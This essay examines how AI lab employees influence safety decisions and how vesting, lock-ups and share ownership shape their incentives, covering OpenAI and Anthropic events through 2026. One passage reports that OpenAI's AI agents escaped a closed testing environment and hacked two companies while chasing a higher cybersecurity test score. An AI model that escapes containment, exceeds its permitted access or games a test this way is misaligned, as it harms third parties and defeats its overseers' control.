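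### What the reversal meant for safety

The board did not dismiss Altman simply to slow OpenAI down. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive that Sunday, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that the new board hired concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development.

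Trust and safety overlap, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a release is safe. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Only OpenAI's board could remove him, and the staff's threat made that power almost useless within five days.

The reversal also led some of the employees who cared most about safety to leave OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he had worried about the company's culture before the crisis. But the loss of three directors who focused on AGI safety helped convince him that the culture would not improve.

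The reversal may still have been better for safety than if the board had refused and most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, where the same researchers would have built the same kind of models without a non-profit overseeing the company. On balance, the episode probably weakened safety governance at OpenAI, since later directors know what may happen if they dismiss a popular chief executive. Besides getting Altman back, the staff kept the money from the tender offer, which went ahead a few months later.

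### Departures from OpenAI's safety teams

At least seven employees who worked on AGI safety left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. They included Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web).

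These researchers made no joint demand, and not all of them chose to leave. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and one other person. The rest left one at a time. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May.

Less than ten days later, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Fortune (2024) listed Altman himself among the members. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had begun training its next frontier model. The timing suggests that the departures embarrassed the company into responding, but it did not restore the team or slow its work. OpenAI made a more definite concession that month when it changed its exit contracts after former staff and journalists exposed their terms.

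OpenAI lost more safety leaders and teams. The Next Web's list includes the AGI Readiness team, which ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months. Gizmodo also described frequent turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders. OpenAI disputes reports that it broke up its Preparedness team in the summer of 2026. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for each type of risk all reported to OpenAI's head of safety.

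In February 2026, staff also protested over consumer products. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned over OpenAI's plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared could lead to users being manipulated. The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed erotic content in ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

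### "Pacing the Frontier" and the Hugging Face break-in

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter to the American government, was the largest staff campaign for caution. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), but none promised to resign if a lab carried on as before.

The signatories were not opposing their employers either. Dario Amodei signed, as did Sutskever and Pachocki, who was by then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, although in the passage that *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes, it spoke of a need to slow AI "at some point in the future". The statement may have made it easier for researchers to discuss a slowdown openly, and the term "pacing" became common among executives. But the letter is poor evidence that staff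 put pressure on a chief executive who also signed it.

OpenAI did slow some of its work that summer, but the more immediate reason was a break-in by its own AI agents. On 21 July it revealed that the agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This was a week before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused the pause.

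In August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work again. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) linked this to a series of security incidents across the industry, and reported that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary. Members of Congress added to growing political pressure with a letter, published by Representative Casar's office, that called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules. Fortune (2026) reported that ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Staff may have influenced both pauses, since the same incidents alarmed many of them, but nobody has shown that either pause depended on their influence.

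### Two public resignations

Jacob Coxon lost more than most departing staff when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months, two months short of when any of his equity would vest. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, possibly as early as mid-October, so he gave up equity that might soon have had a public price. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

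He still held equity in OpenAI, his former employer, which gave him some interest in a competitor's success. But he criticised both companies, and the kind of slowdown he wanted could have reduced the value of his OpenAI shares too. Owning those shares may also have made it easier to give up the unvested ones. Even so, his sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss the warning as a way of making money.

Coxon made no demand that Anthropic could have met to keep him. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared competition would force it to cut corners later. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, stayed in his job but was among the colleagues who backed Coxon. He wrote that "Jacob is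 correct", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views by the next day, and politicians took up his warning. On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI, as Anthropic was already doing. This was a real concession to caution, but Coxon's resignation was only one of several possible causes. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had challenged OpenAI in a letter dated 9 September over reports that it limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki had written, two days before Coxon resigned, that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd. Some of OpenAI's leaders were therefore already moving towards caution.

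David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in an Atlantic essay that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and needed the discipline of a nuclear plant.

Robinson's main objection was to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. This approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable, he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In an interview for Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he repeated that the culture was broken.

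OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, but it did not announce a change in response to Robinson. He had already left, so he could no longer threaten to resign. His criticism is credible because he knew how OpenAI prepared its releases, but any effect it has will come through the public and colleagues who read it.

### OpenAI's political donations and policy positions

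Researchers appear to have had more success in influencing OpenAI's politics. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an intense backlash. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff at the end of September 2026 that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million because the group had become "so much of a distraction".

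Staff pressure on Brockman is well documented. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, draws on internal messages and credits employees with the retreat. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm attributed the retreat more specifically to fear of losing talented staff to Anthropic. If so, this is the closest any recent episode has come to the resignation model, in which managers give way because people might leave for a competitor. Brockman's own explanation is vaguer, since a distraction could mean unhappy researchers, bad publicity or both. The midterm elections were five weeks away at the time.

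The concession also required little of OpenAI. It involved Brockman's personal money, it did not delay a model, and the group had already received the first $25 million. Reducing the money available to opponents of regulation probably favours caution a little, although the group had other wealthy backers, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The evidence that staff influenced OpenAI's position on legislation is weaker. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Staff told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate but based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. Both accounts could be true, since researchers show executives what the technology can do.

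Politicians' complaints give the researchers' account some support. A person close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, and she reports that researchers at Anthropic complicated its attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. However, a critic who wants executives to look weak may exaggerate the staff's power. Other sources close to the companies told her that executives had adapted because regulation now seemed inevitable and they wanted to shape it. If they are right, OpenAI might have backed both bills without any complaints from researchers. OpenAI's change of position on the bills is documented, but the claim that researchers contributed to it comes from people who would like to have had influence.

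### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's donation, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing", according to a letter the three later wrote. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

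OpenAI first said that the fired researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A statement in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI never said publicly what information each person had mishandled.

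The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it.

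Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Wang's version confirms that access was a real issue in her case, even if dismissal was a harsh response. Korbak's and Balesni's versions are more worrying for safety, because they suggest that OpenAI punished staff for contact with the people it had invited to check its work. A company can have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but OpenAI could have given them in writing to the people concerned.

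Unlike the staff in 2023, the three had not threatened to leave. In their letter, they asked OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, to honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to protect open discussion. They also denied being the source of a news article about the difficulty of monitoring Astra. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. It had already made that commitment in September, so the letter secured at most a reaffirmation.

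The dismissals may have a larger effect on people who kept their jobs. The letter describes current employees as afraid to speak, but a research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Employees can become more careful without deciding which account is true. METR and other evaluators depend on lab staff to answer their questions and point out what the evaluators have missed, and someone in Korbak's old job now has reason to clear every answer with a manager first.

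## How vesting and lock-ups raise the cost of leaving

A researcher normally loses her unvested shares whether she resigns or the company dismisses her. She therefore risks the same money by pressing a safety complaint, which could get her dismissed, as by leaving over one. For people who joined before the recent rise in valuations, those shares can be worth many times their salary.

### What a researcher gives up

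The pay a researcher forfeits by leaving depends on the size of her equity grant, the change in the share price since the grant, and how much of the vesting schedule remains. Suppose a lab grants a researcher $4 million of restricted stock units that vest evenly each month over four years, and the share price then triples, making the full grant worth $12 million. If she leaves after 18 months, 30 of the 48 months remain, so she forfeits 62.5% of $12 million, or $7.5 million. Without the rise in price, she would have forfeited $2.5 million.

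A vesting cliff makes a difference only to people who leave early. The table uses the tripled price throughout.

| When she leaves | Cliff | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 5 | 12 months | nothing | $12 million |
| End of month 5 | none | $1.25 million | $10.75 million |
| End of month 18 | either | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |

Removing the cliff reduces her loss from leaving in month five by only about a tenth, because most of her equity would still be unvested. A cliff has its strongest effect just before it ends. At the end of month eleven, one more month of work brings her $3 million at once, compared with $250,000 without a cliff. A researcher who becomes alarmed about a model in month eleven therefore has a good reason to wait before leaving, and the lab may release the model in the meantime.

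How much the $7.5 million deters her also depends on where she wants to go. A rival lab can offer a signing grant that replaces most of what she forfeits, and companies often do this for people they badly want to hire. In the resignation model, this raises g, the gain from the outside job, and offsets much of U. A university, a government institute or an evaluator such as METR has no shares to offer. Vesting therefore deters researchers more from joining the organisations that check the labs than from joining a competitor.

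Vested share options can still tie a researcher to her job. Many companies give departing employees about 90 days to buy the shares or lose the options. A researcher with 50,000 vested options at an exercise price of $10 needs $500,000 to buy the shares, and she may also owe tax on the gain. If the company is private, she may be unable to sell any of the shares to raise the money.

### Why the loss rarely falls to zero

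If the researcher had only one grant, the pay she would forfeit by leaving would shrink every month if the share price held steady, and would reach zero after four years. Companies prevent this by making new grants, usually every year. If a lab grants her $1 million of units annually, with each grant vesting over four years, then just after the fourth grant she has $2.5 million unvested: all of the newest grant, three quarters of the one before, half of the one before that and a quarter of the oldest. The total falls to $1.5 million over the following year, and then the next grant restores it, so she always has unvested pay to lose as long as the grants continue.

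A rising valuation increases the value of the researcher's older unvested grants. If the share price doubles every year, the last quarter of her oldest grant is worth $2 million when she receives her fourth grant, twice what the whole grant was worth when she received it. Her unvested units are then worth $6.5 million instead of $2.5 million, although the lab grants her $1 million in units each year in both cases.

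Growth at the leading labs has been much faster than that. Anthropic's valuation went from about $4 billion to $965 billion in three years, according to a Chinese-language report by Dong (2026). The share price rose by less because the company issued new shares. But even if the price had risen only a hundredfold, an employee three years into a four-year grant would have had unvested units worth 25 times what the whole grant was worth on the day she joined.

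A rival that matches her original grant in today's money cannot make up for this, because it would be offering $1 million a year while her present employer is in effect paying her many times that for having joined early. People who joined a successful lab two or three years ago have the most to lose by leaving, and they often know its systems best.

### Whether equity keeps people in their jobs

Paul Oyer's *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004) uses a theoretical model to explain why companies grant shares to ordinary employees, who can hardly affect the share price. Shares seem a poor way to reward these employees' effort, but they can help a company retain them. When an industry booms, competitors offer workers more, but the workers' own shares also become more valuable, so the company keeps its staff without renegotiating everyone's pay. The model describes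 the AI industry well, since outside offers and valuations have risen together.

Oyer and Schaefer (2005) used data on the options that American companies granted to middle managers to compare possible explanations for the grants. Keeping staff and attracting people who were optimistic about the company fitted the data better than motivating employees to work harder. Anthropic seems wary of attracting people through its shares. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

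The best direct evidence on turnover is *The Option to Quit* (2018), by Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep. They combined US census records of who worked where with data on companies that made large option grants to employees well below the executive ranks. Turnover fell in the years after a grant. To check that the options were the cause, they used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, since companies don't choose those changes. In the third year after the plan began, however, turnover rose by about as much as it had fallen in total before, so the options had mostly delayed departures rather than prevented them.

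Delaying a resignation can be as bad for safety as preventing it. A lab decides on a release within weeks, so a researcher who would have resigned over it but stays two more years puts no pressure on managers while they are deciding. The study covers ordinary employees at listed companies, whose options were worth far less than a frontier researcher's units, so the effect at AI labs could be larger. Yearly grants at the labs might also postpone the wave of departures that the study found in the third year.

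Before a 2005 change in American accounting rules required companies to count options as an expense, more than 700 avoided part of the cost by letting executives' options vest early. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found that the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily rose from about 6% to 19% after early vesting. Companies had to comply at different times depending on when their financial year ended, which helps to separate the effect of vesting from general conditions in those years. Chief executives are richer and older than most researchers, and some could retire, but the size of the increase suggests that unvested equity had kept many of these executives from leaving.

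When the share price falls, employees lose less by leaving, and companies sometimes restore the incentive to stay. Carter and Lynch (2004) studied firms whose employees held options no longer worth exercising. Overall turnover seemed to be lower in firms that reduced the exercise price than in those that didn't, though there was little effect on executives. A lab whose valuation collapsed could do the same, or grant extra units. Staff who want to leave while their unvested equity is worth little may therefore not have long to do it.

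Going public also changes who stays at a company. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared technology companies that went public with those that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls, so Bernstein used market swings in the two months after filing to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. Inventors at companies that listed were more likely to leave, and the patents of those who stayed attracted fewer citations, though the companies also hired new inventors. Cashing out is only one possible reason for the departures, since a listing can also change what managers want from research.

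Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2017), in *Going Entrepreneurial?*, found that after a company goes public, more of its employees leave for start-ups, but moves to established companies do not increase. They attribute this to employees' new wealth, which lets them afford the risk. An AI researcher with the same freedom might start a safety organisation or another lab, and the study does not show which is more likely.

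### Shorter cliffs at the labs

OpenAI used the standard twelve-month cliff until April 2025, when it cut the period to six months, and it told staff in December that it would drop the cliff. Nusca reports that xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without fearing they would be dismissed before receiving any equity. It presumably meant technical risks, but the change also protects a recruit who reports an awkward test result in her first few months.

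In September 2026, Anthropic still required employees to work six months before any equity vested, according to Jacob Coxon, who spoke to Axios after leaving at four months with none. Under OpenAI's current rule, he would have kept about a twelfth of a four-year grant.

Google and Meta also let new staff receive equity early. According to employee-reported pay data on Levels.fyi, Meta's usual grants vest every quarter with no cliff. Google's have often paid out 33% in each of the first two years, 22% in the third and 12% in the fourth. On that schedule, the researcher who leaves after 18 months would give up about $6.1 million instead of $7.5 million. Her yearly pay would drop sharply in the third year unless Google made further grants, so her reason to stay would weaken sooner.

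Labs made most of these changes to compete for recruits, and the changes mainly help people who leave soon after joining. A researcher who joins OpenAI, dislikes what she sees and leaves after three months now loses less than she would have in 2024. The changes do little for someone in her second or third year whose grant has grown tenfold in value.

### Tender offers before a listing

Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in an October 2025 tender offer, at a valuation of $500 billion. Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could take part. OpenAI had permitted sales of more than $10 billion, but some eligible holders apparently preferred to keep shares they expected to rise.

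Anthropic's sales started smaller. In 2025 it reportedly offered to buy back up to a fifth of each person's equity, up to $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. In February 2026 it allowed another sale at $380 billion, according to the finance site Caproasia. In hindsight, employees who sold either time, including any who wanted enough cash to be independent of their employer, gave up a large gain, because the company listed at $1.5 trillion nine months after the second sale.

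A tender offer can also delay resignations. If a sale is two months away and open only to current staff, anyone planning to leave will probably wait. In June 2024, when OpenAI moved to equal terms for current and former employees, CNBC reported that the company had let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares but capped former employees at $2 million. Under the old rule, a person with $10 million of vested shares would keep them all if she left, but she could sell only a fifth of them in the next offer.

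### Anthropic's lock-up and trading rules

Most companies that list their shares stop insiders from selling for about 180 days. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic considered a longer period but settled on releasing shares in stages. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results.

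The 10% limit was already in the company's amended filing of 10 November and applied to former employees too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). According to MarketWatch's reading of the final prospectus, the lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that people will receive only when their units vest or they exercise their options. Someone whose units vest in December may therefore be unable to sell the shares until the spring.

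Under a separate arrangement, each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering itself, for about $280 million at the fixed price of $83, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). An employee with 120,000 vested shares, worth about $10 million at that price, could sell 12,000 of them on the market. Those 12,000 shares would have brought her $1.34 million at the first trade of the day and $983,000 at the close on 24 November, when the price was $81.91. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offering price, Fortune reported. The 42,000 shares she can sell after the annual results would bring in about $5 million at the 4 December price, or $3.4 million at November's low.

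In July 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that Anthropic was also considering making every employee sell shares through a preset plan once the lock-up ends, but had made no final decision. Such a plan fixes the dates, amounts and prices of sales in advance to prevent trading on inside information. Even among America's 100 largest listed companies, only 13% require or encourage directors and executives to trade solely in this way, according to the article. Most employees of listed companies can sell freely for a few weeks after each set of results.

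Anthropic's openness with its staff was one reason for proposing that they sell shares only through preset plans. Dario Amodei gives them long talks twice a month, and the more they know about unreleased models, the greater the risk of insider trading. Preset plans might let the company keep sharing the test results that safety objections depend on. But a researcher who decided to resign the following month could not sell shares earlier than planned to build up savings first. If the rule applied only to current staff, it might encourage some to leave, because former employees could choose when to sell after the lock-up, within the limits of insider trading law.

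### Shares that tie people to the job, and shares that tie them to the price

Only unvested shares depend on keeping the job, although people often describe locked-up shares as golden handcuffs too. Suppose a researcher at a newly listed lab has $8 million of vested shares that she cannot sell until May and $6 million of units that have not vested. If she resigns today, she loses the $6 million but keeps the $8 million, which she can still sell in May. For her, U is $6 million, and it would be the same if the lock-up lasted two years instead of six months.

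Locked-up shares do give her a reason to care about the price until May, even if she leaves before then. If she resigned quietly, the price would probably not move. If she published a warning that lowered it by 5%, she would lose $400,000 on her vested shares. A lock-up may therefore discourage public criticism more than it discourages leaving. The loss is uncertain, because share prices move for many other reasons. In *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, Pau notes that employees of Cerebras, an AI chip company, who kept their shares after its listing saw them fall sharply within six months.

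Locked-up shares can still keep someone in her job indirectly if she has little cash. A researcher with $8 million on paper and $30,000 in the bank may need her salary to pay rent. Anthropic's early release of 10% eases this problem.

### When researchers can afford to resign

A rising share price increases what researchers forfeit by leaving, but it also makes some of them rich enough that the loss matters less. A researcher with $1 million in savings who stays for another $7.5 million multiplies her wealth by 8.5. If she already has $20 million in cash, staying increases her wealth by 37.5%. Resigning would mean giving up $7.5 million in either case, but the loss would probably change her life far less if she already had $20 million. In the model, d also rises with wealth, because it takes more money to compensate a rich person for doing work she thinks is wrong. A $3 million bonus to drop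 her objection would therefore be less likely to persuade her than a researcher with less wealth.

Research on sudden wealth supports a modest version of this. *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) used American tax records and found that single people who inherited more than about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to stop working as those who inherited under $25,000. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found a much smaller response among Swedish lottery winners, most of whom kept working and whose yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize. Neither study covered people who liked their work as much as AI researchers tend to, or resignations on principle.

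Axios noted that other researchers who quit over safety, particularly at Google, left after years of work, when much of their stock had presumably vested. This timing is consistent with the wealth effect, but it would also occur if people needed years to become disillusioned, and Coxon does not fit the pattern.

Anthropic's listing should be the largest test so far. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) estimates that nearly 2,800 employees hold shares worth more than $10 million on paper. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 at the listing, so more than four in five joined within the past two years. On a standard four-year schedule, less than half of the equity they were promised on joining has vested. For most staff, the listing has therefore put a public price on what they would lose by leaving, but has not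 yet given them much cash. The minority who arrived earlier have had longer to vest, and they probably include many of the senior people managers would least like to lose.

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but there was no sign of them by early December. Attention went to Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's coding tool who was rumoured to be joining OpenAI, according to a Chinese-language report on Sina (2026). He had left before the shares began trading, so the listing did not free him to go. Two weeks is too short to judge the listing's effect, especially when staff could sell only a tenth of their stock. More of them will be able to afford to resign after the annual results in early 2027, when they can sell another 35%.

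## Whether owning shares makes staff favour faster development

Anthropic's staff held an estimated $232 billion in options and restricted stock units when the company listed its shares in November 2026, an average of roughly $44 million across about 5,300 employees, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Unvested shares make resigning expensive. Shares, vested or not, could also change what a researcher wants her lab to do, because a faster release may make her richer. Nobody has measured this effect inside an AI lab, so most of the evidence comes from accounting, mortgage finance and experiments.

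### What staff hold

Anthropic's final prospectus lists 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies both by the offering price of $83 to get its total. That overstates what staff could spend. They would have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, about $5.2 billion altogether, and then pay tax. The restricted units, worth about $85 billion or $16 million per employee, had not vested. But the total leaves out shares that staff already owned outright.

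Anthropic did not disclose how this equity is divided among its staff. An outside estimate in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) suggests that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Fore puts the latter number at 400 or more. Only about half the staff appear to hold more than $10 million, so the typical employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. An engineer who joined in 2026 and a manager who joined in 2022 may have very different amounts of money at stake in the same release decision.

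### What a release is worth to a shareholder

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model, and the release has a 0.1% chance of destroying the company but would otherwise add 2% to its value. An employee with the mean stake of $44 million gains $880,000 if the release goes well. The 0.1% chance of losing her whole stake costs her $44,000 on average. If she considers only her shares, she should favour the release.

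She should keep wanting it until the danger is about twenty times greater. Let g be the proportional gain from a successful release and p the chance of ruin. The release pays on average if

(1 − p) × g > p

or, rearranged, if p < g / (1 + g). With g at 2%, the break-even probability is 1.96%. Her stake cancels out of the formula, so an employee with $1 million in shares has the same break-even point as one with $100 million. But the first stands to gain only $20,000 from a successful release and the second $2 million, so the second has a much stronger reason to push for it.

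Harm to outsiders does not enter this calculation because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts themselves. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage, the victims could sue Anthropic until its assets ran out, but they could not pursue an employee for the rest merely because she owned shares. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 1%. Shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion would gain about $30 billion from a successful release and lose $15 billion on average from the risk, a net gain of about $15 billion, while outsiders would lose $100 billion on average.

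Insurance normally passes some of the cost of this harm back to the company, because insurers charge more for riskier activities. Anthropic warned investors that this might not work for AI. In a filing quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry.

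An employee could be among the victims, and Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But fear for her own life may not be enough to make her oppose a single release. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so avoiding a 0.1% risk of death is worth $13,000. A rich person would probably pay more, but even ten times as much is well below $880,000. She would oppose the release only if she cared about other people, thought the danger was greater, or expected to gain much less from the release.

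### Knowingly acting on the share price

Some staff may do this sum roughly and act on the result. Economists have mostly looked for such behaviour in chief executives, who can move a share price and whose pay listed companies must publish. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen examined how investment changed when more of a chief executive's equity was about to vest. Executives often sell soon after vesting, so they care more about the share price then. The vesting dates followed from grants made years earlier, so a shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain any fall in investment around those dates.

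Spending on research and equipment grew more slowly when chief executives had more equity vesting. In a 2013 draft of the study, research spending grew more slowly under a chief executive at the 75th percentile of vesting equity than under one at the 25th. The difference was equal to 37% of the average growth in research spending.

These executives seem to have cut spending whose benefits would have come after they sold their shares. An AI lab would probably alarm investors if it cut research on stronger models, but it might be tempted to cut safety testing, which takes time now and has benefits that investors can hardly see. Anthropic's staff will be in a similar position in early 2027, when the lock-up lets them sell much more of their stock. An employee who planned to sell $5 million of shares would lose $250,000 if news of a delayed model lowered the share price by 5%.

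*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies in regulated industries such as drugs and medical devices had more product recalls when chief executives received more of their pay in stock options. The pay may not have caused the recalls, since companies that tend to take risks may also be more likely to pay this way.

Options can encourage more risk-taking than shares, because someone whose option is close to worthless has little to lose from a bad outcome and a lot to gain from a good one. In *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting* (2006), Burns and Kedia found that companies were more likely to misstate their accounts when the value of the chief executive's options depended more heavily on the share price. They found no such link for restricted stock.

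That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, because its employees' options cost so little to exercise that they behave almost like shares. If the share price fell by half from $83, the average option would lose about 52% of its value. Staff with these options would therefore lose money in a disaster much as ordinary shareholders would, but they would still have no financial reason to care about harm beyond the value of the company.

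### Believing what it pays to believe

Owning shares may also lead a researcher to sincerely believe that the profitable release is the safe one. Test results for AI models are often ambiguous, and the break-even chance of disaster in the example is low. If she would put the chance at 3% without shares but 1% with them, the shares would lead her to support the release without ever choosing money over safety.

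*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether insiders in another industry knew they were selling something dangerous. The economists compared the home purchases and sales of 400 middle managers in mortgage securitisation, which turns home loans into securities for investors, with those of stock analysts and lawyers, who had no special knowledge of housing. Managers who expected prices to collapse should have sold their homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying bigger ones. On average, the managers did neither, and some groups of them increased their exposure to housing.

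So most of these managers probably believed in the boom their pay depended on. The study does not show that the pay caused the belief, since optimists may have chosen to work in mortgages and colleagues may have persuaded one another. But it weakens a common defence of AI labs, that staff who put their own money and future into a technology must have good grounds for thinking it safe.

Experiments provide evidence that a person's interests can cause her beliefs. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of participants the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One bargained for the injured rider and the other for the driver, and both could earn money by correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. When participants learned their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6%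 when they learned it afterwards.

People who already had a side apparently interpreted the same evidence differently. If this happens at AI labs, telling staff to be objective won't help much, because they think they already are. It would be better to agree before a test on which results would stop the release, or to have someone without shares interpret the results.

Google's staff showed something similar in an internal prediction market, where they bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) found that traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google. The bias was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's shares had risen. A rising share price may put people in a good mood whether or not they own stock, but a lab whose valuation has multiplied in a few years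 has had many such days.

### Reluctance to report and loyalty to colleagues

Shares also give staff a reason to keep quiet about a problem. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied American companies accused of misstating their accounts. These companies granted ordinary employees more options during the misreporting than in other years, and more than comparable companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower.

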